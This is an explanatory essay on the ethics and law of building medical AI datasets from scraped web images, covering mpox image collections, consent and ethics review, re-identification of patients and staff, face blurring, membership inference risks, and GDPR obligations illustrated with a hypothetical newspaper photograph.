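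The team sensibly checked every picture with a reverse image search, which finds the web pages where a picture appears, and compared the results with other sources. But this means the researchers could often have learned a patient's name if the original page gave one, even where their cropped version shows only a rash. They would have struggled to argue that the information was not identifiable to them, although the American exemption for public material might still have covered the project.

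A third collection came entirely from health websites. In *Monkeypox Skin Images Dataset (MSID)*, Bala and Hossain (2023) describe the source in one sentence and do not mention consent or ethics review.

### Poor pictures and missing review

Vega and colleagues found that the dataset built by Ahsan and colleagues included pictures from Getty Images, Shutterstock and other stock agencies. Ahsan's team thought it was choosing pictures free for commercial use, but the Google setting it used also returns pictures that require payment. The dataset does not record where each picture came from. Vega's team could not tell whether the pictures showed real patients, whether any test had confirmed the diagnoses, or whether anyone had consented.

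To test what a model learned from the pictures, they also covered the blisters and rashes with rectangles and trained the same type of model as Ahsan's team had used. The model still separated mpox from chickenpox with 94% accuracy, compared with the 97% Ahsan's team had reported. It separated mpox from everything else with 91% accuracy, compared with their 88%. The model must have relied heavily on other differences between the groups of pictures, perhaps the background or the framing.

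An ethics committee weighs the risk to patients against the value of the research, and a dataset that cannot teach a model to recognise mpox has very little value to weigh against even a small intrusion. Simple questions about who the patients were and who had diagnosed them would probably have exposed the problem early. Ahsan's team said the work was part of their training as graduate students in their reply to Vega and colleagues, who rightly put more of the blame on supervisors, reviewers and editors. By November 2022, at least six peer-reviewed publications had cited the dataset or the work based on it, and one of them stated that experts had verified the pictures.

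In *A Web-based Mpox Skin Lesion Detection System* (2023), Ali, Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a few pictures in the first version of their own dataset, MSLD, had wrong labels because no dermatologist had checked them, and that others were of poor quality, with watermarks and distortions. They found similar faults in other mpox datasets, including one with 358 pictures labelled as smallpox, a disease that no longer exists in the wild. They still defend the quick release of unchecked datasets as essential during the first surge of cases.

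### A waiver and a copyright argument

The second version, MSLD v2.0, has 755 pictures of 541 people. Of these people, 143 had mpox, 293 had one of four other diseases (chickenpox, measles, cowpox, or hand, foot and mouth disease) and 105 were healthy. A dermatologist checked every label. This time the team went to the ethics committee of Popular Medical College in Bangladesh, where two of the team members work, and the committee waived consent.

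According to the paper, scraped pictures may be under copyright. Because the dataset was only for research, the committee approved the collection as "fair use", on condition that the team listed and credited its sources. Fair use is an American copyright rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. It protects rights holders and people who want to use their work, and a patient in a photograph is usually neither. A court could find that a copy was fair use even if the patient had never agreed to the photograph.

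The condition about credit also does nothing for patients, since it benefits the photographer or publisher. It may even leave patients slightly worse off, because a list of sources helps readers find the original pages, some of which may include a patient's name or medical history.

The paper's only argument about the patients themselves is that, in most cases, the original source did not disclose identifying details such as the patient's history, so these remained confidential. The paper does not say how many patients had their details disclosed by the source, or what the team did about them. The dataset also includes faces, which can identify someone without any text. The committee may have discussed all this in private, but the published reasoning is mostly about copyright.

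The approval also came late for some of the people shown. Its reference number is from 2023, but the first version had been online since 2022. Aboshosha, Ul Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models*, compared the two versions and found 95 pairs of near-identical pictures between them, nearly all of which were the same photograph. A committee can approve further use of such pictures after they have been released, but by then it is too late to review the release itself.

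### How good was the case for a waiver?

The committee could have given better reasons than the one about copyright. The World Health Organization (WHO) had declared mpox an international emergency in July 2022, and a screening tool might have helped clinics without laboratory tests. The team had planned to photograph mpox patients at its own clinical sites, with the committee's approval, but Bangladesh had no known cases. Tracing 143 mpox patients through case reports and news sites around the world would have been very hard. The pictures were already public, and the team cropped them to the affected area and shrank them to 224 by 224 pixels, so the added risk to most patients was small. A committee following CIOMS could reasonably have waived consent for the mpox pictures on these facts.

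The emergency justifies the second version of the dataset less well than the first, which had no reported ethics review. The 2023 paper reports that cases had come under control and that the WHO had ended the emergency in May. The team argued that another outbreak was possible, and the WHO did declare a second mpox emergency in August 2024. But a team preparing for a future outbreak has time to ask publishers what the patients agreed to.

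The lack of local mpox cases justifies scraping at most 284 of the dataset's 755 pictures, since the rest don't show mpox. Chickenpox, measles and hand, foot and mouth disease all occur in Bangladesh, so the team could have asked local patients, or the parents of children, for consent to photograph them. It could also have recruited 105 healthy volunteers at a university. The paper does not explain why these pictures also had to come from the web.

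The social value has also been modest. Aboshosha and colleagues combined pictures from both versions of MSLD and tested models more strictly than most earlier studies, keeping related pictures together and testing only on originals. Their best system, which combined seven models, missed about 16% of the mpox pictures on average and 31% in the worst of five rounds. They concluded that the public pictures cannot yet support a reliable clinical tool.

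### Stanford's mixed collection

Thieme, Zheng and colleagues gathered 676 mpox pictures for *A deep-learning algorithm to classify skin lesions from mpox virus infection* (2023), under the oversight of Stanford University's ethics committee. Of these, 349 came from scientific publications, 198 from Twitter, 42 from encyclopedia articles and 24 from news articles. The other 63 were new photographs of 12 patients at Stanford's medical centre, all of whom gave informed consent. For comparison, the team added 138,522 pictures of other skin conditions from eight existing collections.

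The team did not seek consent from people in the public datasets and repositories because, according to the paper, consent was not required once the database managers had given permission. Relying on the managers' permission is closer to what CIOMS asks for than anything in the other mpox papers. It makes sense for a dermatology archive, whose managers may know what terms patients agreed to when they were photographed, but much less sense for Twitter or a newspaper. It is unclear from the ethics statement whether the team asked the newspapers or the people who had posted pictures of themselves.

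Those posts were some of the most sensitive material in the collection. Among the Twitter pictures, 56 showed the head and 35 the genital or anal area. People with mpox had posted them during an outbreak that mainly affected men who have sex with men, perhaps to warn others or to show what the disease looked like. Because the patients chose to make these pictures public, the researchers have a better argument for using them than for using a newspaper photograph of an unconscious patient, but the patients had not agreed to help train a model.

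Thieme and colleagues released their data more carefully than the makers of the other mpox datasets. They published a bibliography of their mpox sources instead of the images. They give the references to the social media posts only on request and do not share the Stanford photographs at all. Oddly, this gives the most protection to the 12 patients who consented and leaves the patients in published articles, whom the team did not ask, the easiest to find.

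The consented hospital pictures also gave readers more reason to believe that the model worked on ordinary patients. The team trained it partly on news and Twitter pictures, but tested it only on pictures of laboratory-confirmed mpox, from Stanford and from two published sources. It recognised 91% of the mpox pictures in the whole test set and 89% of those from Stanford. Consented pictures from 12 patients were enough for a useful check.

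### When researchers decide for themselves

Some teams do not seek ethics approval and state that their research didn't need it. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models for Ophthalmic Visual Question Answering with OphthalWeChat* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 3,469 eye images taken from public accounts on the Chinese platform WeChat, where doctors and hospitals post cases. An OpenAI model turned the captions into 30,120 question-answer pairs. The paper states that the research needed neither ethics approval nor consent because it "does not involve data collection from human subjects". It also states that the posts were public and anonymised.

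The conclusion may well be right, since most of the images are scans or close-ups of eyes, and few readers could recognise a patient from one. But the first reason is weak. Under the Common Rule, at least, a study can have human subjects without collecting anything from them directly, if it uses information that is private and identifiable. Xu and colleagues also write that everything in the dataset can be traced to its original source, so whether it is anonymous depends on whether patients can be identified from thousands of WeChat posts. An independent reviewer could have checked a sample. The team instead points to an earlier study that collected pathology images from Twitter, much as Ahsan's team had pointed to Cohen.

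Researchers still use the scraped mpox pictures, and descriptions of them have become more reassuring. MSLD's makers claimed only that most sources did not disclose identifying details. In July 2026, Aboshosha and colleagues wrote that they had used "publicly available, anonymized image data" and did not need approval. They cite Vega and colleagues' critique as a warning about quality, but do not address its point about consent.

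New datasets also reuse pictures from older ones. *MonkeyPox Skin Image Dataset for Computer Vision (MPox-Vision)* (2025) combines pictures from earlier public datasets and new web searches. Its makers ran reverse image searches, kept only pictures with verified sources, and had two experts choose 200 pictures for each condition. These steps address many of the quality problems that Vega and colleagues found, but the dataset's description does not mention consent or an ethics committee.

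Researchers applied elaborate privacy technology to pictures that were probably already on the open web. Their system, reviewed in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Monkeypox* (Chadaga, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), trains models without moving sensitive medical images between computers. It used 1,428 mpox pictures and 1,764 others, the same numbers as in the augmented version of MSLD, which anyone could download.

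When a study reuses existing images, readers often cannot check whether an ethics committee reviewed the original collection, or what it approved. *Use of AI in Identification of Sexually Transmitted Infections and Anogenital Dermatoses*, a systematic review from October 2025, found that 121 of 140 studies (86.4%) relied on open-source data, and only 103 (73.6%) properly referenced their image databases.

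## Can patients and hospital staff be identified from the pictures?

The makers of scraped datasets often describe their pictures as anonymous because they have not attached any names. Re-identification means working out who is in a supposedly anonymous picture or record, and how hard this is depends on who is looking. A neighbour may recognise a patient at a glance, while a stranger needs a name or a page that gives one. Data protection law has its own test of when a person is identifiable, but in practice identification depends on the clues in a hospital photograph and what someone can find by following them.

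### Clues in the picture and around it

The face is the most obvious clue to a person's identity. The patient was identifiable in only about a tenth of the case-report photographs that Marshall and colleagues examined, but the proportion is probably much higher in photographs of hospital scenes, because press photographers usually want to show the patient's face.

Other parts of a picture can identify someone too. Samson, Barazani and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Aware Visual Language Models*, collected pictures that they considered "explicitly traceable to an individual". Their categories include tattoos, fingerprints, passports and number plates as well as faces. They left out hair colour, which an earlier dataset had counted as private, because it cannot identify anyone on its own. In a hospital, though, details like hair colour can identify someone when combined with others, since perhaps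 only one red-haired person was on a particular ward on the day of a particular bus crash.

A hospital photograph can also show a name badge, a patient's wristband or a whiteboard with names on it. A uniform, a sign or the room itself may reveal which hospital it is. A monitor may display the patient's name beside the heart rate. Ray and colleagues could not simply black out the screens in ERVQA, because they wanted some of its questions to test whether models can read medical machines.

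A caption may name a person even when nothing in the picture identifies them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, a collection of links to 12.8 billion web images with their captions, which AI researchers released in 2023. Hong and colleagues used a program to search a random sample of 12.8 million entries, then checked the suspicious ones by hand. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption that gave the child's full name and medical condition. Such pictures often came from news articles or blogs, and Hong and colleagues think the parents may have agreed to the article. If so, they probably did not expect the picture and the name to end up together in a training set.

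Image files can also contain metadata recorded by the camera. About 102,000 files in the sample had a location field. Hong and colleagues re-examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%, about 6% of which also had someone's full name. The name fields are for the photographer or the camera's owner, so they rarely identify a patient, but the coordinates could identify the hospital.

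### From a label to a name

Suppose a local newspaper reports a fire at a bakery. Its photograph shows a man on a trolley in an emergency department while a nurse adjusts his oxygen mask. The article names both the nurse and the patient, Paul Renner, a 52-year-old baker. A research team finds the photograph through an image search and adds it to a link-only dataset. The entry consists of the picture's web address, the question "Is this patient's airway at risk?" and the answer "Yes, the soot around his nose suggests that he has inhaled smoke."

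The entry does not include Renner's name, but the web address in it leads to the newspaper, which names him. Anyone who follows the address can link the entry's medical opinion to Renner. Blurring his face in the team's copy would not prevent this, because the address leads to the original picture.

The team could instead share the pictures and withhold the web addresses, but people can still trace pictures with reverse image search, as the makers of the mpox dataset MSLD did. An ordinary image search can also lead to the source, since Google Images puts a link to it under each result. Marshall and colleagues used these links to record where each case-report photograph was stored.

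Tracing is harder once the original page is gone. In April 2025, 21.4% of the pictures in Hong and colleagues' sample could no longer be downloaded, although all of them could when CommonPool was built two years earlier. The dataset still contained the missing pictures' captions, including any names in them.

Samson and colleagues also share links, even though they chose their pictures because people can be identified in them. They give access only on request, and researchers must agree to delete the pictures after use. Restricting access reduces the number of people who have the links, but it doesn't make anyone in the pictures anonymous.

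### Hospital staff

Staff are often easier to identify than patients. They wear name badges, and many hospitals put staff photographs on their websites. Reporters often name the doctor or nurse in a picture because they also quote that person in the story. A ward has a limited number of staff, so a colleague who knows the hospital and the date may recognize someone from only a partial view.

The risks are different for staff. A photograph of a nurse at work usually reveals nothing about the nurse's health, and staff who take part in a press visit generally expect to be named. Their main risk comes from the labels. For example, if a question about protective equipment, like ERVQA's, were asked about the bakery fire, the answer might be "No, the nurse is not wearing gloves."

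The nurse may have just taken the gloves off or been about to put them on, and nobody can tell from a single photograph. But a manager, a regulator or a patient's lawyer who came across the entry would see a medical expert criticizing someone named in the newspaper. The nurse has had no chance to reply and probably doesn't know the entry exists. An annotator who wanted only to test a model's visual recognition could ask whether the nurse is wearing gloves, without asking whether the nurse is breaking a rule.

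Masks and gowns make staff harder to recognise, but some software can still tell them apart. *Beyond Role-Based Surgical Domain Modeling* (2025) reports that body shape and movement distinguish operating-theatre staff more reliably than the colours and textures in a picture. *Mitigating Biases in Surgical Operating Rooms with Geometry* (2025) gives an example of four surgeons who look almost alike in ordinary colour pictures but differ in height, which a camera that measures distance can detect.

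Neither finding poses much threat to staff in news photographs. The second study used two small datasets, a simulated one with recordings of five people and another with recordings of 13. It is far easier to pick out one of 13 known colleagues than one of a hospital's whole staff. An ordinary photograph also does not record a person's true height or movement. The findings matter more for video, which Ray and colleagues hope future work will explore.

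### Eye bars, cropping and blurring

Medical journal editors rightly consider the traditional disguise, a black bar over the eyes, inadequate, since it leaves the mouth, hair and shape of the face visible.

Cropping works better when researchers need only a patch of skin. A stranger is unlikely to recognize a patient from a rash on the forearm, unless the picture also shows a tattoo. But cropping protects patients much less if the dataset lists its sources, as MSLD's ethics committee required, because people may then be able to find the uncropped picture.

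For whole scenes, the usual protection is to blur the faces. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) tested how this affects image recognition, using a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare recognition models. Only three of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet's best-known version are kinds of people, but the team found 562,626 faces, spread over 17% of the 1.43 million pictures. They located the faces with Amazon's face detection software and paid online workers to correct the results. In 20 categories chosen for their difficulty, the software missed an average of 2.15 faces per 50 pictures, and the workers reduced this to 0.95.

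The team then trained 15 types of model on three versions of the collection: the original, one with blurred faces and one with grey rectangles over the faces. It counted an answer as correct if the right category was among a model's top five guesses. On average, accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points with blurring and 0.7 with the rectangles. Yang and colleagues recommended face blurring as a standard step for future datasets, but warned that it does not guarantee privacy, because people and software may still recognise someone from cues such as height and clothing.

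CommonPool's makers applied the idea on a much larger scale, without paid checkers. They ran a free face detector over the collection, and the download program blurs the faces the detector found. To see what it had missed, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's software on 100,000 random pictures. Amazon's software found faces in 1,445 pictures where the free detector had found none. The team checked all 1,445 and confirmed human faces in 854, while the rest were drawings or mistakes. This implies that the whole collection contains between 100 and 119 million pictures with human faces that the program does not blur.

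The free detector missed faces in 854 pictures, which is less than 1% of the collection and about one for every 30 pictures in which it found a face. Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 pixels, the area of a square 20 pixels wide, so a stranger would struggle to recognise them. Even so, 52 of these pictures came with a name and 48 showed a young child. The missed faces were darker and younger on average than the ones the detector found, so the protection may be uneven, although the team cautions that its age estimates came from unreliable software.

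Blurring has other weaknesses that a better detector would not fix. Hong and colleagues found 139 pictures of people whose full name appeared with their religion, race or sexual orientation. In 119 of these, the program would have blurred at least one face but left the name in the accompanying text. They also found passports, driving licences and credit cards, and estimated that the full collection has at least 136,000 CVs belonging to people they could trace online. Users can switch the blurring off, and the published coordinates of each face make it easy to extract the faces.

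A small team can avoid many of these failures by looking at every picture. ERVQA has so few photographs that its team could have found every face, badge and wristband within a few days. But hiding these details is harder when a dataset is released only as links, because users download the original pictures from the newspapers. The team would have to supply a program that hides the same areas in each user's copy, and users could switch it off, as they can with CommonPool.

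Software that looks for more than faces could help with larger collections. Samson and colleagues tuned small models, which take both pictures and text, to flag private pictures. The models reached an F1 score of 85% with only 100 training pictures. This score combines the share of private pictures a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model trained only on faces and number plates also did well on bank cards, so a similar tool might learn to spot hospital wristbands.

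Samson and colleagues also found that some existing datasets for testing such tools contained many mistakes. In one, 540 of the 1,254 pictures labelled as public contained people, although the dataset defined pictures of people as private. A tool could score well on that dataset and still miss many of the people it should protect.

### When the face carries the medical sign

Blurring reduced accuracy so little in ImageNet partly because most of its categories are animals and objects. Accuracy fell much more for things that people wear on their faces, by 8.7 percentage points for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. The loss was also larger when more of the picture was blurred, averaging 0.3 points in categories where blurring covered less than 1% of the picture and 4.0 points where it covered 8% or more.

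Yang and colleagues did not test medical pictures, but many hospital pictures have the same problem as the masks. A stroke, one of the conditions that ERVQA's makers searched for, often makes one side of the face droop, which is hard to see when the face is blurred. Ali and colleagues write that the mpox rash usually appears on the face, the palms and the soles of the feet, so blurring faces would hide the rash in many of the pictures that doctors most need.

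A team can preserve more useful evidence by blurring faces selectively. It could blur the faces of relatives and bystanders in almost every picture, and those of patients whenever the question concerns something else, such as a drip or a monitor. The team could then focus on getting consent from the smaller group of patients whose faces are needed to answer the question.

Artificial pictures could also replace real ones. Festag (2026), in *Ensuring data protection for eye images by combining fine-tuned image synthesis*, tried this with photographs of the iris, the coloured part of the eye, whose pattern can identify a person. Festag tuned an image generator on 2,000 photographs of 704 people. Some of the artificial eyes were so similar to a real one that they could have identified the person, so Festag added a filter that detected more than 97% of these privacy threats.

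The filter worked, but the safe pictures were less realistic than the risky ones. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, where a lower score means a closer match, the risky pictures scored 51.3 against the originals and the safe ones 82.6. Artificial faces for a stroke dataset would have to hide the patient's identity but still show exactly the right droop. A doctor would also need to check them, since a small error in the droop could change the correct answer.

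### What a trained model can reveal

A hospital may keep its dataset private and still let the public use a model trained on it. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a patient's record tries to find out whether a particular model was trained on it. The attacker submits the record, for example a chest X-ray, and sees how confident the model is in its answer. Models are often slightly more confident about examples they were trained on, so unusually high confidence suggests that the X-ray was one of them. The attacker judges what is unusual by comparing the model's confidence with that of other models.

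*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) measured how well such attacks work on individual patients. Its seven clinical datasets included chest X-rays, mammograms, heart recordings and emergency department records. None consisted of news photographs. The closest was Fitzpatrick 17k, a set of 16,523 skin pictures from two online atlases.

The team trained 200 models on each dataset, each with a random half of the patients. For any record, about 100 models had therefore seen it in training and about 100 had not. The team compared the confidence of the two groups with this formula:

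AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and spread (standard deviation) of the confidence, on a transformed scale, of the models trained on the record. μ₀ and σ₀ are the same figures for the models trained without it, and Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The score is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. A score of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than chance, and 1 means the attacker can always tell. To reach 0.95, the gap between the averages must be about 1.64 times the combined spread. If a patient had several records, the team used the highest score, because an attacker needs to recognise only one record to find the patient.

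Averaged over all records, the attacks did little better than guessing, but for a few patients they almost always succeeded. In an announcement from the Technical University of Munich (2026), Knolle said earlier assessments had measured only the average risk across all patients.

The minority was also larger with more powerful models. For the skin pictures, no patient had a score of 0.95 or higher with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with a much larger model that was considerably better at diagnosis. The one-in-ten figure counts every picture as a different patient, because Fitzpatrick 17k does not record which pictures show the same person.

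Patients from small groups tended to be the most exposed. In the emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were nearly 13 times as common by the same comparison. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a later study of chest X-ray models, notes that group size explains only part of this pattern.

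Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models, using a third for comparison. The attacks took little computing power and scored 0.61 and 0.65 on average. The test was somewhat artificial because the X-rays in each model's training set came from different hospitals than those outside it, but a real attacker would probably face a similar mixture.

The harm from a membership inference attack depends on what membership in the training set reveals. If developers trained a model only on cancer patients' records, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has had cancer. When a dataset of news photographs is published, anyone can check, without an attack, whether it includes a particular picture. Membership inference is more relevant when a company scrapes pictures of patients and doesn't publish the list. A few patients might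 even benefit by using it to find out whether a model was trained on their pictures.

Image generators create a more direct risk because they can sometimes reproduce their training pictures. Hong and colleagues describe earlier research in which Stable Diffusion and Imagen produced almost identical copies of training images when prompted with their captions. Prompting a generator with a caption that named a patient could in principle reproduce a photograph that the newspaper had since deleted. Knolle and colleagues tested only diagnostic models, so it is unclear whether generators expose the same kinds of patients.

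One mpox system trained its models without moving the images between computers, but Knolle and colleagues point out that this cannot stop membership inference, because the attacker queries the finished model. Differential privacy is more effective because it adds random noise during training, which limits how much any one record can change the model. In the team's experiments, stronger settings protected patients better, though some patients with several records were still more exposed than the single-record guarantee implied.

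Knolle and colleagues therefore recommend setting the limit for each patient instead of each record. Developers who use scraped pictures may find this difficult, because they would need to know which pictures show the same person. Differential privacy also applies only to the trained model, so it doesn't protect the people in a published dataset.

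## What does data protection law require of the dataset's makers?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, binds almost anyone who handles information about people, so it can cover a research team that has never treated a patient. American health privacy law mainly covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors.

The GDPR puts most of its duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing includes collecting, storing, labelling and publishing. Suppose a private research institute in Munich is the controller and adds the newspaper photograph of Paul Renner, the baker hurt in the fire, to a dataset of emergency room scenes.

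### Is the photograph personal data?

Personal data is information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Someone is identifiable if the controller or anybody else could work out who they are by means that people are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The draft lists pictures alongside names and contact details as data that directly identify someone.

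Renner's photograph easily meets this test. The institute may not have recorded any names, but it has a web address that leads to his name. If Renner had died, the GDPR would no longer protect him, but it would still protect the nurse beside him.

The labels are Renner's personal data too. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script relate to the candidate as well as to the examiner. By the same reasoning, an annotator's opinion that Renner has inhaled smoke relates to Renner.

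It is harder to say whether the picture is personal data for someone who receives it without the address. The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar problem in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), an EU agency collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The answer depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. The ruling concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data identically, as Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies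 Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

Deloitte could not decipher the codes it held, whereas anyone who downloads Renner's photograph can see his face and run a free reverse image search. The ruling therefore offers little to the makers of scene datasets, though it is more useful for close-ups. A tight crop of a burn on a forearm, shared without its web address, may not be personal data for the people who download it, but it remains personal data for the institute as long as the institute keeps the address.

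### Is it health data?

The GDPR prohibits processing special category data, including health data, unless a listed exception applies. Information about someone's medical care counts as health data if it reveals something about their health. The threshold is low. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under an earlier law, the court found health data on a Swedish parish worker's web page, which said that a colleague had injured her foot. A photograph of a man wearing an oxygen mask on a hospital trolley reveals at least as much, and the label adds a tentative diagnosis.

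Under the GDPR's preamble, not every photograph should be treated as special category data, but this doesn't change the status of what Renner's picture reveals about his lungs. The passage is about biometric data, such as the measurements that face recognition software takes to identify people. It means that his face is not special category data merely because it is a face.

### A legal basis

The institute needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases to process any personal data, and for health data it also needs an exception. Consent is a legal basis, but the institute has not asked for it. The EDPB states that neither putting one's data on an open web page nor a site's failure to block scrapers counts as consent to scraping. Public universities often rely on a task in the public interest, set out in law. Private bodies usually rely on legitimate interests.

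To rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, the institute must have a lawful and clearly described interest, must need the personal data to pursue it, and must show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. Testing whether AI models can understand emergency rooms is a legitimate interest. It is less clear that the institute needs the personal data, because it could photograph actors or consenting patients, or blur the faces that its questions do not require. The EDPB expects controllers to consider synthetic data, set precise criteria for what they collect, and look for a less intrusive method that works equally well.

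In balancing the interests, the EDPB gives people's rights more weight when the data are sensitive and when people would not expect the use. It thinks people are more likely to expect reuse if they made the information public themselves. In one of its examples, a company may generally rely on legitimate interests to build a text generator from material that people had clearly made public. The company also respects copyright objections, names its sources, limits memorisation and makes it easier for people to exercise their rights. In another example, a company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator and has no safeguards cannot rely on legitimate interests.

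The guidelines are still a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, and they cover only private bodies that scrape for generative AI. But the legal basis they discuss is the same for other scraped datasets, and the institute would have a plausible case for relying on it if it kept the dataset small, blurred most faces and controlled access. Its more serious problem is that Renner's picture contains health data.

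### Did the patient make the picture public?

One exception to the GDPR's ban covers data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public", so publication by somebody else isn't enough. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice asked whether people had intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make their data accessible to the general public.

If Renner had posted a selfie from the trolley on an open account, the institute could probably use the exception for that picture. The same is probably true of the pictures that people with mpox posted of their rashes on Twitter. If a photographer took Renner's picture while he was struggling to breathe, and the newspaper published it without asking him, the exception doesn't apply, however many people saw it.

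If Renner invited the photographer and agreed to publication, he acted deliberately to make the picture public, and a court might accept that he did so through the newspaper. However, the GDPR requires the controller to show that it complied, which is hard for a team that found the picture through a search engine.

The labels are a problem even for the selfie. Renner may have made his bandages public, but he did not publish the opinion that soot around his nose suggests smoke inhalation. In a 2024 case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court of Justice held that his mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not allow Meta to process other data about it. The labels in an annotated dataset are additional data of this kind.

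### The research exception

The GDPR also allows the processing of health data for scientific research, but only on the basis of EU or national law with suitable safeguards. For a German body like the institute, that law would be section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which permits research on health data without consent if the processing is necessary and the controller's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. The researchers must anonymise the data as soon as the research allows and store identifying details separately until then.

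Under section 27, the institute could perhaps keep Renner's picture on its own servers and test models with it. Releasing the dataset would be much harder, because researchers may publish personal data only with consent or if publication is indispensable for presenting findings about contemporary events, and a benchmark of emergency rooms hardly meets that second condition. Releasing only links would not solve the problem, since the link leads to Renner's name.

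Other countries have different research laws, so a team in France or Sweden might reach a different answer. The EDPB published draft guidance on research in April 2026, but Inside Privacy's *Guidelines 1/2026* (2026) notes that the draft does not cover national laws on research or health data. A team with members in several countries would have to check each country's laws.

Some developers argue that the ban should not apply fully to sensitive data they scrape by accident. They cite *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling on search engines in which the Court of Justice applied the ban within the limits of an operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne used similar reasoning when it declined to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court thought people mentioned in other users' posts could ask for their sensitive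 data to be removed. The EDPB accepts the argument only for incidental and residual data, and only from controllers who try to keep such data out and delete what they find. A team that searches for "stroke patient in hospital" is looking for health data, so it cannot use this argument.

### Why the newspaper's exemption does not pass to the dataset

The newspaper processed the same health data when it printed the photograph, but newspapers usually do not have to satisfy all these rules. The GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and they have exempted journalism from many of its provisions. The exemption depends on why the data is processed. The newspaper uses the picture to inform readers about a fire, but the institute uses it to measure a model's performance and so needs its own justification.

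The Court of Justice interprets journalism broadly. In *Satamedia* (2008), it included any activity whose sole object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, whether or not a media company carries it out. But in *Buivids* (2019), about a man who put a video of police officers on YouTube, it added that not everything people publish online is journalism.

The institute has a better argument under the same article of the GDPR, which also mentions academic expression. A scholar who prints Renner's photograph in a paper about press coverage of accidents is expressing an academic view, and could reasonably ask for protection similar to a journalist's. It is harder to argue that a file of pictures for testing software expresses anything about Renner. National laws also differ in how far they protect academic work.

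### Telling the patient

A controller who gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must normally tell that person within a month. The controller must explain who holds the data, where it came from, why it is being used and what rights the person has. Controllers are exempt if telling people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, an exemption intended particularly for research.

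In the EDPB's examples, a developer doesn't have to contact people individually after collecting posts by thousands or millions of them, going back 20 years and without direct identifiers, but must do so after collecting recent posts by 5,000 people with their full names and email addresses. Renner's dataset falls between the two. It covers only a few hundred people, some of them named, but the institute has nobody's email address. The GDPR doesn't require controllers to identify people just to comply with it, so the institute doesn't have to trace an unnamed patient. It could at least ask the newspaper to forward a letter to anyone the article names.

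In 2019 the Polish regulator fined the data company Bisnode about €220,000. Bisnode had gathered details of several million business owners from public registers. It emailed about 90,000 of them to tell them, but only put a notice on its website for the rest because it considered letters too expensive. The regulator rejected this argument because the company had postal addresses or telephone numbers. More than 12,000 of those emailed objected to the use of their data, which suggests that many people care once they know. A Warsaw court later agreed with the regulator about the owners still in business but told it to reconsider the fine.

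Even with the exception, the institute must publish a notice with the information. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of the scraped web addresses. Such a list would help Renner find out that he is in the dataset, but it would also point strangers to the article. The institute could let people search by newspaper or date without publishing the address beside the medical label.

Coding the data before sharing them doesn't free the institute from its duty to tell people who will receive their data. As Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains, the court in that case assessed this duty from the controller's position at the time of collection, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte, the recipient, could identify anyone.

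An institute that used a commercial model to draft questions, as ERVQA did, would normally also need a contract restricting what the model's owner could do with the photographs, and a lawful way to send them outside the EU.

### The same test for the nurse

The nurse in Renner's photograph is named in the article, so the picture is also the nurse's personal data. It usually isn't the nurse's health data, because a picture of someone adjusting a patient's oxygen mask doesn't reveal that person's own health. To process it, the institute therefore needs a legal basis but no exception to the ban on processing special category data, so it could realistically rely on legitimate interests.

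Some pictures of staff contain special category data. A photograph of nurses on strike under a union banner may reveal union membership, which the GDPR protects as strictly as health data. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the ban on processing such data also applies when the sensitive information can only be inferred, so a photograph of someone wearing a religious symbol at work might count too.

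The institute should still blur the nurse's face if the question is about Renner's airway, since the GDPR allows it to keep only the data it needs. It should also avoid judging the nurse's conduct in its labels, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Telling the nurse is simpler than telling Renner, because the hospital can usually pass on a message.

### Makers outside the EU

The GDPR covers controllers established in the EU, wherever they process data. It also covers controllers elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Using a picture of a European's face does not by itself bring a controller under the GDPR. The ERVQA team in India probably falls outside it, since the team did not offer the patients goods or services or monitor their behaviour.

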